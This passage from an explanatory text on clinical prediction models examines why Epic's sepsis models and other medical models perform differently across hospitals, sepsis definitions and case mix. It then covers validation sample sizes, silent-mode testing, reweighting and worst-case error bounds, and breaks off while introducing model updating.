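No single test establishes that a patient has sepsis, so researchers define it by combinations of test results, treatments and diagnosis codes. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had counted patients as having sepsis if hospitals billed for it, and had dated its start to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team instead used the surveillance criteria of the Centers for Disease Control and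 Prevention (CDC), or diagnosis codes combined with signs of inflammation and organ failure. Singh did not think Epic's analysis was wrong, but he considered its definition imprecise and not the one that matters to patients.

*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) later measured how much the definition of sepsis can matter by scoring one version of Epic's newer model against three definitions on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham. Two of the definitions rely on staff having taken a culture, which is a laboratory test for bacteria in blood or another body fluid.

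| Definition | Main use | Main criteria | Cases | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research | Culture and antibiotics, with worsening organ function | 5,832 (2.9%) | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reporting | Signs of inflammation with organ dysfunction | 2,366 (1.2%) | 0.94 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | CDC surveillance | Culture, sustained antibiotics and organ dysfunction | 3,881 (2.0%) | 0.85 |

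All three rows used the same patients and model, so changing the definition of sepsis was enough to change the AUROC by 0.09. The Michigan result was 0.13 to 0.20 below Epic's reported range. If definitions matter about as much for the first version of the model, they could explain a large part of that gap but probably not all of it. Dutta and colleagues also cite a test of the first version that used diagnosis codes and found an AUROC of 0.83, at the top of Epic's range. The definition could explain that result too, although the patients in that test may also have been easier to rank.

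Sepsis-3 and the CDC definition count patients as septic only if staff ordered cultures and antibiotics, so a model's correct alert for a patient whose sepsis nobody recognised would look like a false alarm.

### Doctors' suspicion as a predictor

The first version of the model used antibiotics as a predictor. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the possible reasons for the model's poor results elsewhere. An antibiotic order often means a doctor already suspects an infection.

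*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) tested how much the model depended on such orders. The study used 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan, 4.9% of them with sepsis, and took each patient's highest score up to each of three cut-off times.

| Scores included | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
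| Only scores before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only scores before the criteria and before any order suggesting sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The orders in the last row were for antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or lactate, a blood test that helps show how severe an infection is. In 85% of the sepsis cases, staff placed at least one of these orders before the patient met the criteria. When Kamran and colleagues removed the scores that came after an order, the model ranked patients no better than chance. Jenna Wiens, a co-author, said in University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) that some of the model's data probably "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion".

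The drop from 0.62 to 0.47 supports that explanation, but two other things may have contributed. An earlier cut-off gives the model fewer test results to use. Taking each patient's highest score also gives patients with long stays more chances to score high. At Michigan, patients without sepsis stayed for a median of 86 hours, whereas patients with sepsis met the criteria after a median of 5 hours. *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (Do, Rockenschaub and colleagues, 2026) found that comparing patients over similar lengths of time raised a different model's highest-score AUROC by 0.08. The Michigan figures may therefore be somewhat too low.

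Alerts also came late in Houston. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) covered 145,885 encounters in two county emergency departments. For predicting sepsis within the next six hours, the model had a sensitivity of 14.7% and a PPV of 7.6%. Counting alerts at any time during the hospital stay raised sensitivity to 41.5% and PPV to 31.4%, but half of the correct alerts came after sepsis had begun.

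Ostermayer and colleagues think differences between their mostly Hispanic and Black patients and Epic's original patients probably contributed to these results. Their data do not establish this because they did not compare the model's accuracy between racial groups. They also defined sepsis using the Sepsis-3 criteria, which Epic had not used to develop the model. They counted alerts rather than scores, and an alert appeared only when someone opened the patient's chart, so part of the low sensitivity may reflect how often staff opened charts.

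### Nine hospitals, one model

In 2023, Lyons and colleagues compared the Epic sepsis model's performance at nine hospitals, using more than 800,000 encounters from January 2020 to June 2022. The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more cancer patients, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) lists the figures for each hospital.

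| Hospital | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| C | 4.0% | 0.72 |
| I | 4.8% | 0.72 |
| G | 5.2% | 0.66 |
| H | 6.5% | 0.60 |
| F | 7.2% | 0.69 |
| D | 7.7% | 0.69 |
| E | 8.2% | 0.70 |
| A | 12.0% | 0.54 |
| B | 12.1% | 0.56 |

A higher rate of sepsis cannot lower the AUROC by itself, so the hospitals must have differed in other ways. Lyons and colleagues suggest that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in sicker patients. A cancer patient without sepsis, for example, may have abnormal blood counts and a fast pulse because of chemotherapy. This is a difference in case mix, like the one that arises when doctors refer difficult ovarian tumours to specialist centres.

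The pattern depends heavily on hospitals A and B. Among the other seven, the AUROC has no clear trend as sepsis becomes more common. Nine hospitals are also too few to separate the effects of sepsis rates, other illnesses and cancer, or to rule out that the hospitals with the sickest patients also order tests differently.

Evidence from within a single hospital makes the case-mix explanation more plausible. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* uses data from one institution where an expert unit confirmed every case, so neither the hospital nor the definition varied. In the emergency department, 95.1% of the clinical variables had a statistically significant association with sepsis, compared with 37.7% in intensive care. White blood cell counts and some other standard signs failed to separate patients with and without sepsis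 in some departments. (The percentages also depend on how many patients each department had, since a weak association is easier to detect in a large group.)

### Pooling the studies

Patel and colleagues reviewed 22 studies of Epic's prediction tools, covering more than 2.3 million patients at 34 sites. For the sepsis model, the pooled AUROC was 0.65 (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 0.70). The whole interval is below the range of 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic reported.

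Only three studies of the sepsis model met the review's criteria, so the pooled AUROC of 0.65 covers fewer places than the size of the review suggests. Nine of the 11 sites in those studies are the hospitals in the table above, and the other two entries are both the University of Michigan. The two Michigan studies cover overlapping dates, so many of the same hospitalisations are probably counted twice. Nearly all of the variation between results reflected real differences rather than chance, so the AUROC at a given hospital could be well above or below 0.65.

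Epic's deterioration index, which predicts death or an unplanned move to intensive care, performed about as well as Epic reported, with a pooled AUROC of 0.79 compared with Epic's figure of 0.80. One reason may be that hospitals record deaths and transfers more consistently than sepsis. Another Epic index, which predicts death within a longer period, fell short even though deaths are well recorded. Its pooled AUROC was 0.76, compared with 0.89 in Epic's data. Two of its three studies included only cancer patients and found AUROCs of 0.71 and 0.73. The third, of adults aged 65 or older, found 0.82. Case mix probably accounts for much of the shortfall.

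In a statement that appears in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, Epic replied that the studies had largely tested first-generation models and that each hospital can adapt its current sepsis model to local patients. The company added that it already advises customers to test and customise the models locally. The reply is fair about sepsis, because all three sepsis studies tested version 1. But in August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations still used version 1, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used version 2.

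### Version 2 at four health systems

Epic released version 2 of its sepsis model in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, predicts sepsis as defined by the Sepsis-3 criteria instead of by billing codes, and can be tuned on a hospital's own records. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, each of which had tuned the model before turning it on. To compare the sites, they found the score threshold that would catch 60% of sepsis cases at each one.

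| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Patients without sepsis flagged at that score | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| PPV at that score | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

Michigan's AUROC of 0.82 is not comparable with the 0.63 from the 2021 test, because the earlier test included only patients admitted to the hospital, while the new one also included emergency patients who went home. Many of those patients are easy to recognise as low-risk, and including them tends to raise the AUROC. At Mass General Brigham, for instance, version 2 had an AUROC of 0.89 for all encounters but only 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department.

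Wong and colleagues also ran both versions on the same patients, which is a fairer comparison. Version 1 had AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.84 across the four systems and PPVs of 7% to 14%, and Version 2 did better at every site.

Version 2 also depended less on doctors having already acted. When Wong and colleagues ignored every score after the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the AUROC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03. At Mass General Brigham, Dutta and colleagues found that the AUROC for Sepsis-3 did not fall when they removed scores after an order for blood cultures or antibiotics, but it fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they removed scores after a lactate order. Some of version 2's predictions may therefore still depend on staff already suspecting sepsis.

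### What local tuning fixed

Tuning lets the model learn how test results and treatments relate to sepsis at each hospital, so it can correct for relationships that differ from those in the original data. But version 2 also uses a new type of model and a new definition of sepsis. All four health systems tuned it, so their results cannot show how much of the improvement came from tuning rather than from these other changes.

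A test of the untuned model suggests that the other changes mattered a great deal. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) applied the untuned model to 31,951 hospital encounters in the Tufts Medicine system near Boston. The AUROC was 0.86, within the range of the four tuned models. At a threshold of 25, which Epic recommends as a starting point, sensitivity was 62% and PPV was 14.5%. Sepsis may have been easier to predict in Tufts patients than in those in Michigan or Oregon, so this does not show that tuning is useless. To measure the effect of tuning, researchers would have to run both versions on the same patients.

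Even after local tuning, the same score meant different things at different hospitals. Michigan needs a threshold of 14 to catch 60% of cases, so it would catch far fewer with Emory's threshold of 37. Dutta and colleagues, who trained version 2 on about 250,000 local encounters, also warn that the scores are not probabilities, so a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk. Each hospital still has to choose its threshold using its own outcomes.

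Tuning also cannot make sick patients easier to tell apart. Michigan's PPV was lower than MetroHealth's, even though its sepsis rate was more than twice as high, which should have raised its PPV. The PPV was lower because the model flagged 17% of patients without sepsis at Michigan, compared with 4% at MetroHealth. If Michigan's figure had also been 4%, its PPV would have been about 39%. The difference in PPV therefore came from how well the model ranked patients, and Michigan's higher prevalence made that difference smaller.

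Case mix is a likely reason AUROCs differed between hospitals. The two systems with the lowest AUROCs, Michigan and Oregon, contributed data only from large academic referral centres, and more of their sepsis cases began after patients had left the emergency department. At Mass General Brigham, a single locally trained model had an AUROC of 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on ordinary wards and 0.76 in intensive care. At Tufts, the AUROC was 0.86 for patients aged 34 to 69 but 0.75 for those over 69. Length of stay may also explain the differences among the four health systems. At Emory and MetroHealth, the typical patient without sepsis stayed for only about five hours, so there was little time for a high score to cause a false alarm.

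Local practice affected which patients had a usable score. Version 2 is unreliable in the first hour unless a blood count is available, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour and had no blood count. This removed 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan but only 10% at Emory. A threshold that catches 60% of the remaining cases therefore catches about 42% of all cases at Michigan and 54% at Emory. Faster blood tests might help, but adjusting the model cannot supply missing results.

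Most alerts were still false. Staff would have to respond to 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis within 12 hours. The true performance may be slightly worse, because alerts can prompt doctors to order the cultures and antibiotics that form part of the definition of sepsis. Wong and colleagues think this effect was small, because the hospitals were already using version 1 alerts and sepsis rates did not change after they switched versions.

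How researchers count predictions can affect the results as much as the model does. When Tuttle and colleagues repeated their analysis hour by hour, testing whether each score predicted sepsis in the next eight hours, the AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.62 and the PPV from 14.5% to 4%. Wong and colleagues found AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.85 for individual predictions over 12 hours. The lower figure at Tufts could mean that tuning helps, but the methods also differ. Tuttle and colleagues compared patients at the same hour of their stay and then averaged the results, so giving all patients higher scores soon after arrival, when sepsis is most common, would not raise the AUROC.

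Small hospitals may not have enough data to tune the model. Epic recommends using at least 35,000 hospital or emergency encounters, according to Patel and colleagues.

### An American model in Berlin

A model can lose much of its discrimination even when researchers move it from one intensive care unit to another. Do and colleagues trained a neural network on 67,056 stays in MIMIC-IV, the Boston hospital records, to predict every hour whether sepsis would begin in the next six hours. When they applied it without retraining to 40,132 stays at the Charité hospital in Berlin, the AUROC fell from 0.84 to 0.67.

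Sepsis was more common in Berlin (10.3% of stays) than in Boston (5.6%), but that cannot explain a lower AUROC. The definition of sepsis may explain part of it. The Berlin data had no culture results, so Do and colleagues treated at least three days of antibiotics as evidence of a suspected infection. Under this definition, every Berlin patient with sepsis had received antibiotics for that long, compared with 74% of those in Boston.

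Clinical practice and case mix also differed. In Berlin, 43% of patients received drugs to raise their blood pressure, compared with 13% in Boston. The Berlin patients may have been sicker, or their doctors may have used these drugs more readily. The network's inputs also included which measurements were missing, which may have made its predictions less accurate if Berlin staff ordered tests differently. Do and colleagues did not test the effects of these differences separately, so the study cannot show which mattered most.

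Do and colleagues showed that part of the drop in AUROC from Boston to Berlin came from the method of evaluation. Patients without sepsis are usually stable in the hours before they leave intensive care, which makes them easy to classify. When the researchers ended these patients' data at times that matched the onset of sepsis in other patients, the AUROC fell by 0.06 in Boston and barely changed in Berlin, so the gap shrank from 0.17 to about 0.11.

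The remaining loss would mean more false alarms for staff. At a threshold that flagged 80% of the hours before sepsis, patients without sepsis triggered an alarm about every four hours in Boston and every two hours in Berlin. Silencing repeat alarms for four hours reduced false alarms in both cities, but Berlin's rate was still more than twice Boston's.

### Sepsis Watch in Ohio

Duke University's Sepsis Watch transferred more successfully to a new health system. Valan, Prakash and colleagues tested it on 205,005 encounters at four emergency departments of Summa Health, a community health system in Ohio (*Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*, 2024; journal version 2025). The AUROC ranged from 0.906 to 0.960.

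This shows that a model developed at an academic centre can rank patients well in community hospitals, but not that Sepsis Watch is better than the Berlin network or Epic's model. Much of its apparent advantage may come from the setting. Emergency departments see everyone from people with sprained ankles to people in shock, which makes patients with sepsis easier to pick out than in intensive care, where nearly everyone is seriously ill. Epic's version 2 also had an AUROC of about 0.90 in the emergency departments at Mass General Brigham. Only a test of the models on the same patients, with the same definition of sepsis, could separate the effect of the setting from the quality of the model.

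False alarms would still be common. The area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average PPV across levels of sensitivity, was only 0.18 to 0.25 at the four departments. Several of the researchers also had a commercial interest in the result, because they had written software licensed to Cohere Med, which employed some of their co-authors.

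## Estimating performance in a new population before use

Hundreds of hospitals had adopted Epic's first sepsis model by the time the Michigan test showed how poorly it ranked patients there by risk. Analysts can often estimate such a result in advance, but the accuracy of the estimate depends on their data about the target population. They may have records of local patients with known outcomes, records without outcomes, or only published averages, such as the area's mean age.

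### What an internal result is worth

In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, Eniolade (2026) used the records of 400 patients from a hospital in Vellore, India, to train five models that detect chronic kidney disease. All five had a perfect AUROC of 1.00 on 61 held-out patients. On 97 patients from Boston, their AUROCs ranged from 0.48 to 0.58, about as good as guessing.

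The Boston patients came from a small demonstration version of MIMIC-IV, and Eniolade calls the exercise a stress test rather than an external validation. Seven of the 24 predictors were missing from that dataset, so every Boston patient got the typical value from the Indian data for each of those seven. Only 23 of the 97 patients had kidney disease, so an AUROC near 0.5 has a margin of error of about ±0.14.

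The two datasets may also have recorded some of their shared predictors differently. Eniolade defined kidney disease in Boston by a formula based on creatinine, which was one of the models' predictors, so ranking patients by creatinine alone should have worked very well. Instead, the logistic regression appears to have labelled all 97 patients as diseased. It was right for 23.7% of them, exactly the share with kidney disease. A difference in units or scales between hospitals could cause a failure like this, and no internal test would reveal it.

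A model that flags high-risk pregnancies had a smaller drop in AUROC. Its developers trained it on public datasets from Asia and tested it on 382 records from three hospitals in southwestern Nigeria. *Asian AI models fail in Nigerian maternal care* (Yesil, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.964 internally and 0.865 in Nigeria. The model still ranked patients well, but its calibration error rose from 4.5 to 23.4 percentage points. At a specificity of 80%, its sensitivity fell from 96% to 75%.

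The internal AUROC had a 95% confidence interval of 0.955 to 0.972, far above the Nigerian result. Such an interval accounts only for chance variation in which patients from the same source are in the test set. The AUROC in Nigeria also depended on the training data. It was 0.920 for models trained on one public source and 0.816 for models trained on another.

In the Nigerian data, the AUROC was only 0.581 among women in the highest third of blood glucose. The confidence interval is wide (0.430 to 0.732), and patients with similar values of an important predictor are harder to rank. But the model still wrongly flagged two thirds of the women in this group who were not at high risk.

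A poor external result can also come from the way developers trained the model. *A Vision Transformer for ECG-Based Detection of Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction* (2026) reports a test of a neural network that detects a weakly pumping heart. Among 4,092 external patients, the average predicted risk was 28.4%, but only 8.7% had the condition. The researchers attribute the overestimate to their training method, which gave extra weight to patients with the disease. A correction fitted only to internal data brought the average down to 8.6%, so most of the error was probably present before the model was used on new patients. Checking calibration on held-out internal data first would reveal this kind of error.

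### How many local patients a test needs

The most direct method is external validation on patients from the target population whose outcomes are known. The sample must include enough people with the disease, so it has to be large when the disease is rare.

For AUROC, the required number of patients is approximately

N = k / [SE² × φ(1 − φ)]

where φ is the prevalence, SE is the standard error the analysts are willing to accept, and k depends only on the AUROC (0.049 when it is 0.80). To get a 95% confidence interval from 0.75 to 0.85, SE has to be about 0.0255. Shah, De Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *A note on closed-form solutions for estimating sample size*, give the exact formula and the figures in the first and last rows below. The middle rows apply their formula to the diabetes model.

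| Prevalence | Patients needed | Cases among them |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 302 | 151 |
| 30% (regional hospital) | 360 | 108 |
| 10% (surrounding area) | 840 | 84 |
| 1.8% | 4,252 | 77 |

When a disease is rare, 1 − φ is close to 1, so the formula requires about 75 cases. Adding thousands of healthy people creates many more pairs for calculating the AUROC, but the same few cases appear in all of them.

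Calibration usually needs a larger sample. If a model is well calibrated, the margin of error of its expected-to-observed ratio is roughly

1.96 × √[(1 − φ) / number of cases]

With 100 cases and a prevalence of 10%, the margin of error is 19%, so a perfectly calibrated model could seem to predict a fifth too many cases. Reducing the margin to 10% takes about 346 cases, or 3,460 adults from the area. *P-POSSUM Falls Short*, a study of complications after ovarian cancer surgery, estimates that testing a future model would take 1,538 patients if 20% have a serious complication, and 18,839 for deaths, which affect 2%.

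The calibration slope can be even harder to measure. In a worked example for a covid-19 model, *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models* (2025) finds that measuring the AUROC requires 359 patients, the ratio 425, and the slope 1,056. Allowing for uncertainty about the model's performance and the prevalence raises the total to 1,181. The journal version of *Bayesian Sample Size Calculations* points out that validating a neural network requires no more patients than validating a simple score, because validation does not refit the model.

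An older rule of thumb is to include at least 100 cases, and ideally 200 or more (Collins, Ogundimu and Altman, 2015, *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*). Snell, Archer and colleagues (2021) found in *External validation of clinical prediction models* that simulating the planned study was more reliable than rules of thumb.

A large validation sample does not help if it does not represent the new population. The regional hospital's analysts would have to invite a random sample of adults from the area and give all of them a blood test. If they used only adults whose doctors had already ordered the test, the validation data would have the same selection problem as the training data.

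### Leaving out one hospital at a time

Developers who have data from several hospitals can simulate using a model at a new one. They train the model on all but one hospital, test it on the one left out, and repeat for each hospital. Statisticians call this *internal-external validation*. The antibiotic resistance study used it with four medical centres.

The spread of the results is as important as the average. Suppose a model has AUROCs of 0.74, 0.78, 0.80, 0.82, 0.84 and 0.88 at six hospitals. The average is 0.81, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.76 to 0.86. A seventh hospital needs a *prediction interval*, which is the range where its own AUROC will probably fall:

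average ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n)

Here n is the number of hospitals, s is the standard deviation of their results (0.049), and t is 2.57 for six hospitals. The interval runs from 0.68 to 0.94. This simple version treats each hospital's AUROC as exact. More patients at the same six hospitals would barely narrow the interval, because the model's true performance differs between hospitals.

Prediction intervals for published sepsis models are also wide. *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults* (Lee, Won and colleagues, 2026) pooled 34 studies and found an average AUROC of 0.913 (confidence interval 0.887 to 0.933), with a prediction interval of 0.660 to 0.983. The studies tested different models, so the prediction interval reflects differences between models as well as between hospitals. Many of the studies reused the same public datasets, so the 34 studies cover fewer populations than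 their number suggests.

The performance of some models varies much less. The covid-19 model's developers tested it in eight regions, and the results implied that its calibration slope in a new region would probably be between 0.95 and 1.04.

A prediction interval assumes that the new hospital resembles the ones in the study, so an interval calculated from six academic centres is a poor guide to how a model will perform at a rural clinic. A developer with only one hospital can instead hold back the most recent year of data for testing. This shows whether the model still works at that hospital in a later period, but doesn't test it at a different hospital.

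### Running the model without showing the results

A hospital can run the model on current patients and store its predictions without showing them to doctors, then compare the predictions with the patients' outcomes. *All models are local* (Youssef, Pencina and colleagues, 2023) recommends this *silent mode* as a step before use, including at hospitals that have no historical data.

A silent run on live patients can reveal problems that don't show up in old records. For example, a historical file may list a morning blood result under the time a nurse took the sample, although the laboratory reported it three hours later. A model tested on that file would get the result three hours earlier than it would in live use. Visible alerts, such as those for sepsis, can also change the outcomes that analysts use to judge a model. A silent run avoids this because doctors can't react to predictions they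 don't see.

The main drawback of a silent run is the time it takes. If a clinic sees 100 new adults a week and 10% have diabetes, measuring the AUROC to within 0.05 takes about two months, and measuring the expected-to-observed ratio to within 10% takes about eight. For a model that predicts heart attacks over ten years, a silent run can check the inputs but not the predictions.

The clinic must also test the patients for diabetes, because its usual diagnoses miss some cases.

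### Weighting when local outcomes are unknown

Sometimes analysts know what the target population looks like but not who in it has the disease. They can then give more weight to the hospital patients who resemble people in the target population. Let U stand for the characteristics that determine who enters the records, such as age and insurance. The frequency of each combination of U, predictors X and outcome Y is

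in the target population: p(U) × p(X,Y|U)

in the records: p(U|S=1) × p(X,Y|U,S=1)

If selection depends only on U, then people with the same U have the same pattern of predictors and outcomes whether or not they are in the records. The second factors are therefore equal, and dividing the first line by the second gives the weight:

w(U) = p(U) / p(U|S=1)

Analysts estimate the model's average error in the target population by multiplying each held-out patient's error by w(U) and averaging the results. By Bayes' rule, w(U) also equals P(S=1) / P(S=1|U), so it is the inverse probability weight from the gallstone example multiplied by the constant P(S=1).

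In the earlier example where selection depended only on age and obesity, older people with obesity made up 70% of the hospital's patients but 20% of the area's adults. Each of these patients gets a statistical weight of 0.2/0.7, or 0.29, and every other patient gets 0.8/0.3, or 2.67.

| | In the records | Weight | After weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older with obesity, diabetes | 294 | 0.29 | 84 |
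| Older with obesity, no diabetes | 406 | 0.29 | 116 |
| Everyone else, diabetes | 6 | 2.67 | 16 |
| Everyone else, no diabetes | 294 | 2.67 | 784 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 1,000 |

The estimated prevalence falls from 30% to 10%, and the model's estimated AUROC rises from 0.70 to 0.86. Both estimates match the true figures for the area. The analysts needed only the share of adults there who are older and have obesity, so they did not have to test anyone in the area.

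Counting the people in each group becomes impractical when there are many characteristics. Analysts can instead train a second model to distinguish hospital patients from people in the target population, using equal numbers of each. If the model estimates a 75% chance that a patient comes from the target population, based on their characteristics, that patient's weight is 0.75/0.25, or 3.

Weighting makes the estimate less precise. In the table, six patients are weighted to represent 16, so one unusual patient can change the estimate a lot. The *design effect* is a standard measure of this loss of precision. It equals the number of patients times the sum of the squared weights, divided by the square of the sum of the weights. Here it is 2.2, so the 1,000 weighted records are about as informative as 457 unweighted ones.

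The method requires two strong assumptions. One is that the analysts have measured every cause of selection. In the other version of the example, the hospital had records for 30% of people with diabetes and 7.8% of those without it, regardless of age or obesity. Weighting by age and obesity would then give a prevalence estimate of 21%, twice the true figure. Analysts who know the local prevalence can compare it with the weighted estimate, because a mismatch means that the weights have not fully corrected for selection.

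The second assumption is that every kind of patient in the target population appears in the records. If the hospital has no patients under 30, the weight for people in their twenties requires division by zero.

### A worst-case bound from summary statistics

Hospitals rarely have data on every cause of selection in the surrounding population. A census may give the full distribution of age and income, but only the overall share of people with a disability. Liu and colleagues designed their method for this situation. It estimates an upper bound on the model's average error in the target population.

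Suppose 20% of the hospital's patients over 65 have a disability, and the model is wrong for 30% of them and 10% of the other patients over 65. Its error rate for this age group is 14%. If disability affects who enters the records, the error rate among all people over 65 in the area could be different. Nobody knows how many of them have a disability, but the error rate can't exceed 30%, the rate if all of them did.

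The general method treats each combination of predictors and outcome separately. Let K be the causes of selection whose full distribution in the target population is known, and H the other causes. Then

target error ≤ average over the records of [w(K) × φ × error]

φ = largest value of p(X,Y|K,H,S=1) for any H / p(X,Y|K,S=1)

The argument has three steps:

1. Weighting by w(K) corrects for the known causes, as before. This leaves an unknown quantity, p(X,Y|K), which is how common each combination of predictors and outcome is among people in the target population with the same K.
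2. That frequency is an average over people with different values of H. An average cannot exceed its largest component, so the largest one can replace it.
3. If K and H together include every cause of selection, each component is the same in the records as in the target population, so analysts can calculate it from the records.

The ceiling can be higher than the error in any real population because the method takes the largest value separately for each combination. In the disability example, the ceiling could exceed 30%.

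Analysts also have to identify H. The algorithm fits a formula for each patient's chance of being in the records, so that the weighted records match the target population's published means or variances. It repeats the fit on many resampled versions of the data. A variable counts as a cause of selection if the confidence interval for its coefficient excludes zero.

### How well the bound works

Liu and colleagues tested the bound on 255,612 participants in All of Us, the US research programme. They treated the participants as the target population and simulated selecting a biased sample based on characteristics such as income and insurance. They trained models on the sample to predict health outcomes. Because they had everyone's data, they could calculate the models' true error in the target population.

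Allowing for a small tolerance, the bound was at or above the true error in 97% of tasks, compared with 82% for the next best method, weighting by the known causes alone. In fully synthetic data, the figures were 90% for the bound, 29% for weighting by the known causes alone, and 50% for the best of the other methods.

This comparison favours the bound, because the other methods estimate the error itself rather than an upper limit, and even a good estimate will often be slightly too low. In All of Us, the weighted estimates of log loss, a measure that penalises confident wrong predictions, were on average 0.01 too low, whereas the bound was 0.06 too high. In 5% of cases the bound was too high by more than about 0.17. For a disease that affects 10% of people, giving everyone a 10% risk has a log loss of 0.33, so an excess of 0.17 could make a useful model look worthless. Liu and colleagues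 also chose prediction tasks in which selection did substantial harm.

A more realistic test used data with real selection bias, with MIMIC-IV as the biased sample and All of Us as the target population. For high blood pressure and type 2 diabetes, which both datasets record, the bound was close to the true error. For death in hospital, the true error could not be calculated from All of Us, but the bound predicted that a model trained on data from the Boston hospital would do worse elsewhere, which agrees with earlier research. The test compared the bound with the true error for only two outcomes, and All of Us does not perfectly represent the US population, as its high rate of diabetes shows.

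The bound can be too low when selection is very strong or the sample is small, because some kinds of patients are then missing from the records. Liu and colleagues suggest several checks, including the design effect, which a cautious analyst might want to be far below 10. A high design effect is a warning but does not prove that the bound has failed. In the All of Us tests, the bound's own weights had a design effect of about 26, yet the bound nearly always held.

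The bound can also fail when people enter the records because they have the disease. The method assumes that people with the same K and H are equally likely to be in the records whether or not they have the disease, and its search cannot identify the outcome as a cause of selection. The regional hospital's records would violate this assumption if people came to the hospital because of their diabetes. The method also works best with a few categorical variables, so it is not yet suitable for X-rays or hourly vital signs.

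A low upper bound is reassuring if the assumptions hold. A high one is harder to interpret, because the model may be poor or the bound may be loose. In that case, Liu and colleagues advise delaying use and collecting more representative data or correcting the model.

### Should every hospital validate its own model?

Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues argued in 2023 that no prediction model is ever truly validated, because patients and the ways staff measure things differ between places and change over time. They concluded that researchers should develop fewer new models and run more and better validation studies of promising ones.

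Youssef and colleagues go further and want to replace external validation as the main test with *recurring local validation*, in which each hospital tests the model on its own patients before use and again at regular intervals. Software companies already monitor their machine learning models in this way. Researchers often choose external datasets because the data are available, and companies then sell the model to hospitals that those datasets do not represent. Youssef and colleagues cite a test of a mortality model at 179 US hospitals, where differences between hospitals significantly affected its performance.

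The argument is strongest for models whose predictors reflect how a hospital works, such as test orders. Youssef and colleagues say that if a model for hospital readmission worked equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, one would have to ask how that was possible. For a model based mainly on biology, good results at many varied hospitals are better evidence that it will work at the next one.

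Small hospitals are the main difficulty for this proposal. A clinic with 20 diabetes cases a year would take about four years to collect the 84 cases needed for a reasonably precise AUROC, and the model or the patients might have changed by then. Such a clinic has to rely partly on results from similar places. Youssef and colleagues reply that there are no validated measures of how similar two populations are, and that hospitals with similar patients can still have very different workflows and equipment. They still recommend a pilot phase. The study of liver surgery at six hospitals has since found that calibration errors tended to grow with a measured difference between patient groups. Similarity may therefore be a useful guide, but six hospitals are too few to set a safe limit on that difference.

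Repeated checks also become harder to interpret once doctors act on the predictions. If a model flags patients who would have deteriorated, but early treatment prevents it, the flags will look like false alarms. Local validation cannot detect a model's errors when the local records contain the same errors, such as missed diagnoses.

External validation is still useful for ruling out models before a silent trial. A hospital cannot run silent trials of hundreds of models, and a model that has failed at several similar hospitals is a poor candidate. Youssef and colleagues accept that external validation builds confidence in a model for a well-defined population, but they object to treating it as proof that the model will work everywhere.

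### What studies should report

A hospital can judge whether a study applies to its own patients only if the researchers describe the patients they studied. TRIPOD+AI, a reporting guideline for studies of prediction models, recommends that researchers explain how representative their data are and how the development and evaluation data differ in setting, eligibility, predictors and outcome. It also recommends reporting performance with confidence intervals, including for key groups of patients.

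PROBAST+AI is a tool for judging whether a study's results are likely to be biased and whether they apply to the intended setting. Lee and colleagues used a framework based on it to assess the sepsis studies. They examined the choice of patients, the predictors, the definition of sepsis and the analysis, including how researchers handled missing data. Many of the studies gave incomplete information about calibration, external validation or missing data.

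Hospitals can also set their own pass marks before they see any results, which makes a disappointing result harder to excuse. Eniolade did this for the kidney models with eight criteria, including an AUROC of at least 0.85 and a calibration error of at most 10 percentage points on the external patients. The five models scored between 2 and 4 points out of 16, and each got 2 of those points automatically because the code was public.

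## Adapting a model to a new population

A hospital that gets poor results from a model can often repair it instead of replacing it. The options range from changing a single number in the model to training a new one on data from local patients.

All of these repairs use data from patients with known outcomes, and those patients have to represent the people on whom doctors will use the model. The regional hospital's diabetes model already fits the hospital's records, so updating it with more records from the same hospital would change almost nothing. The analysts need outcomes from a sample of adults in the surrounding area.

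### From one number to a new model

The smallest repair, an *intercept update*, adds the same amount to everyone's log odds:

new log odds = a + old log odds

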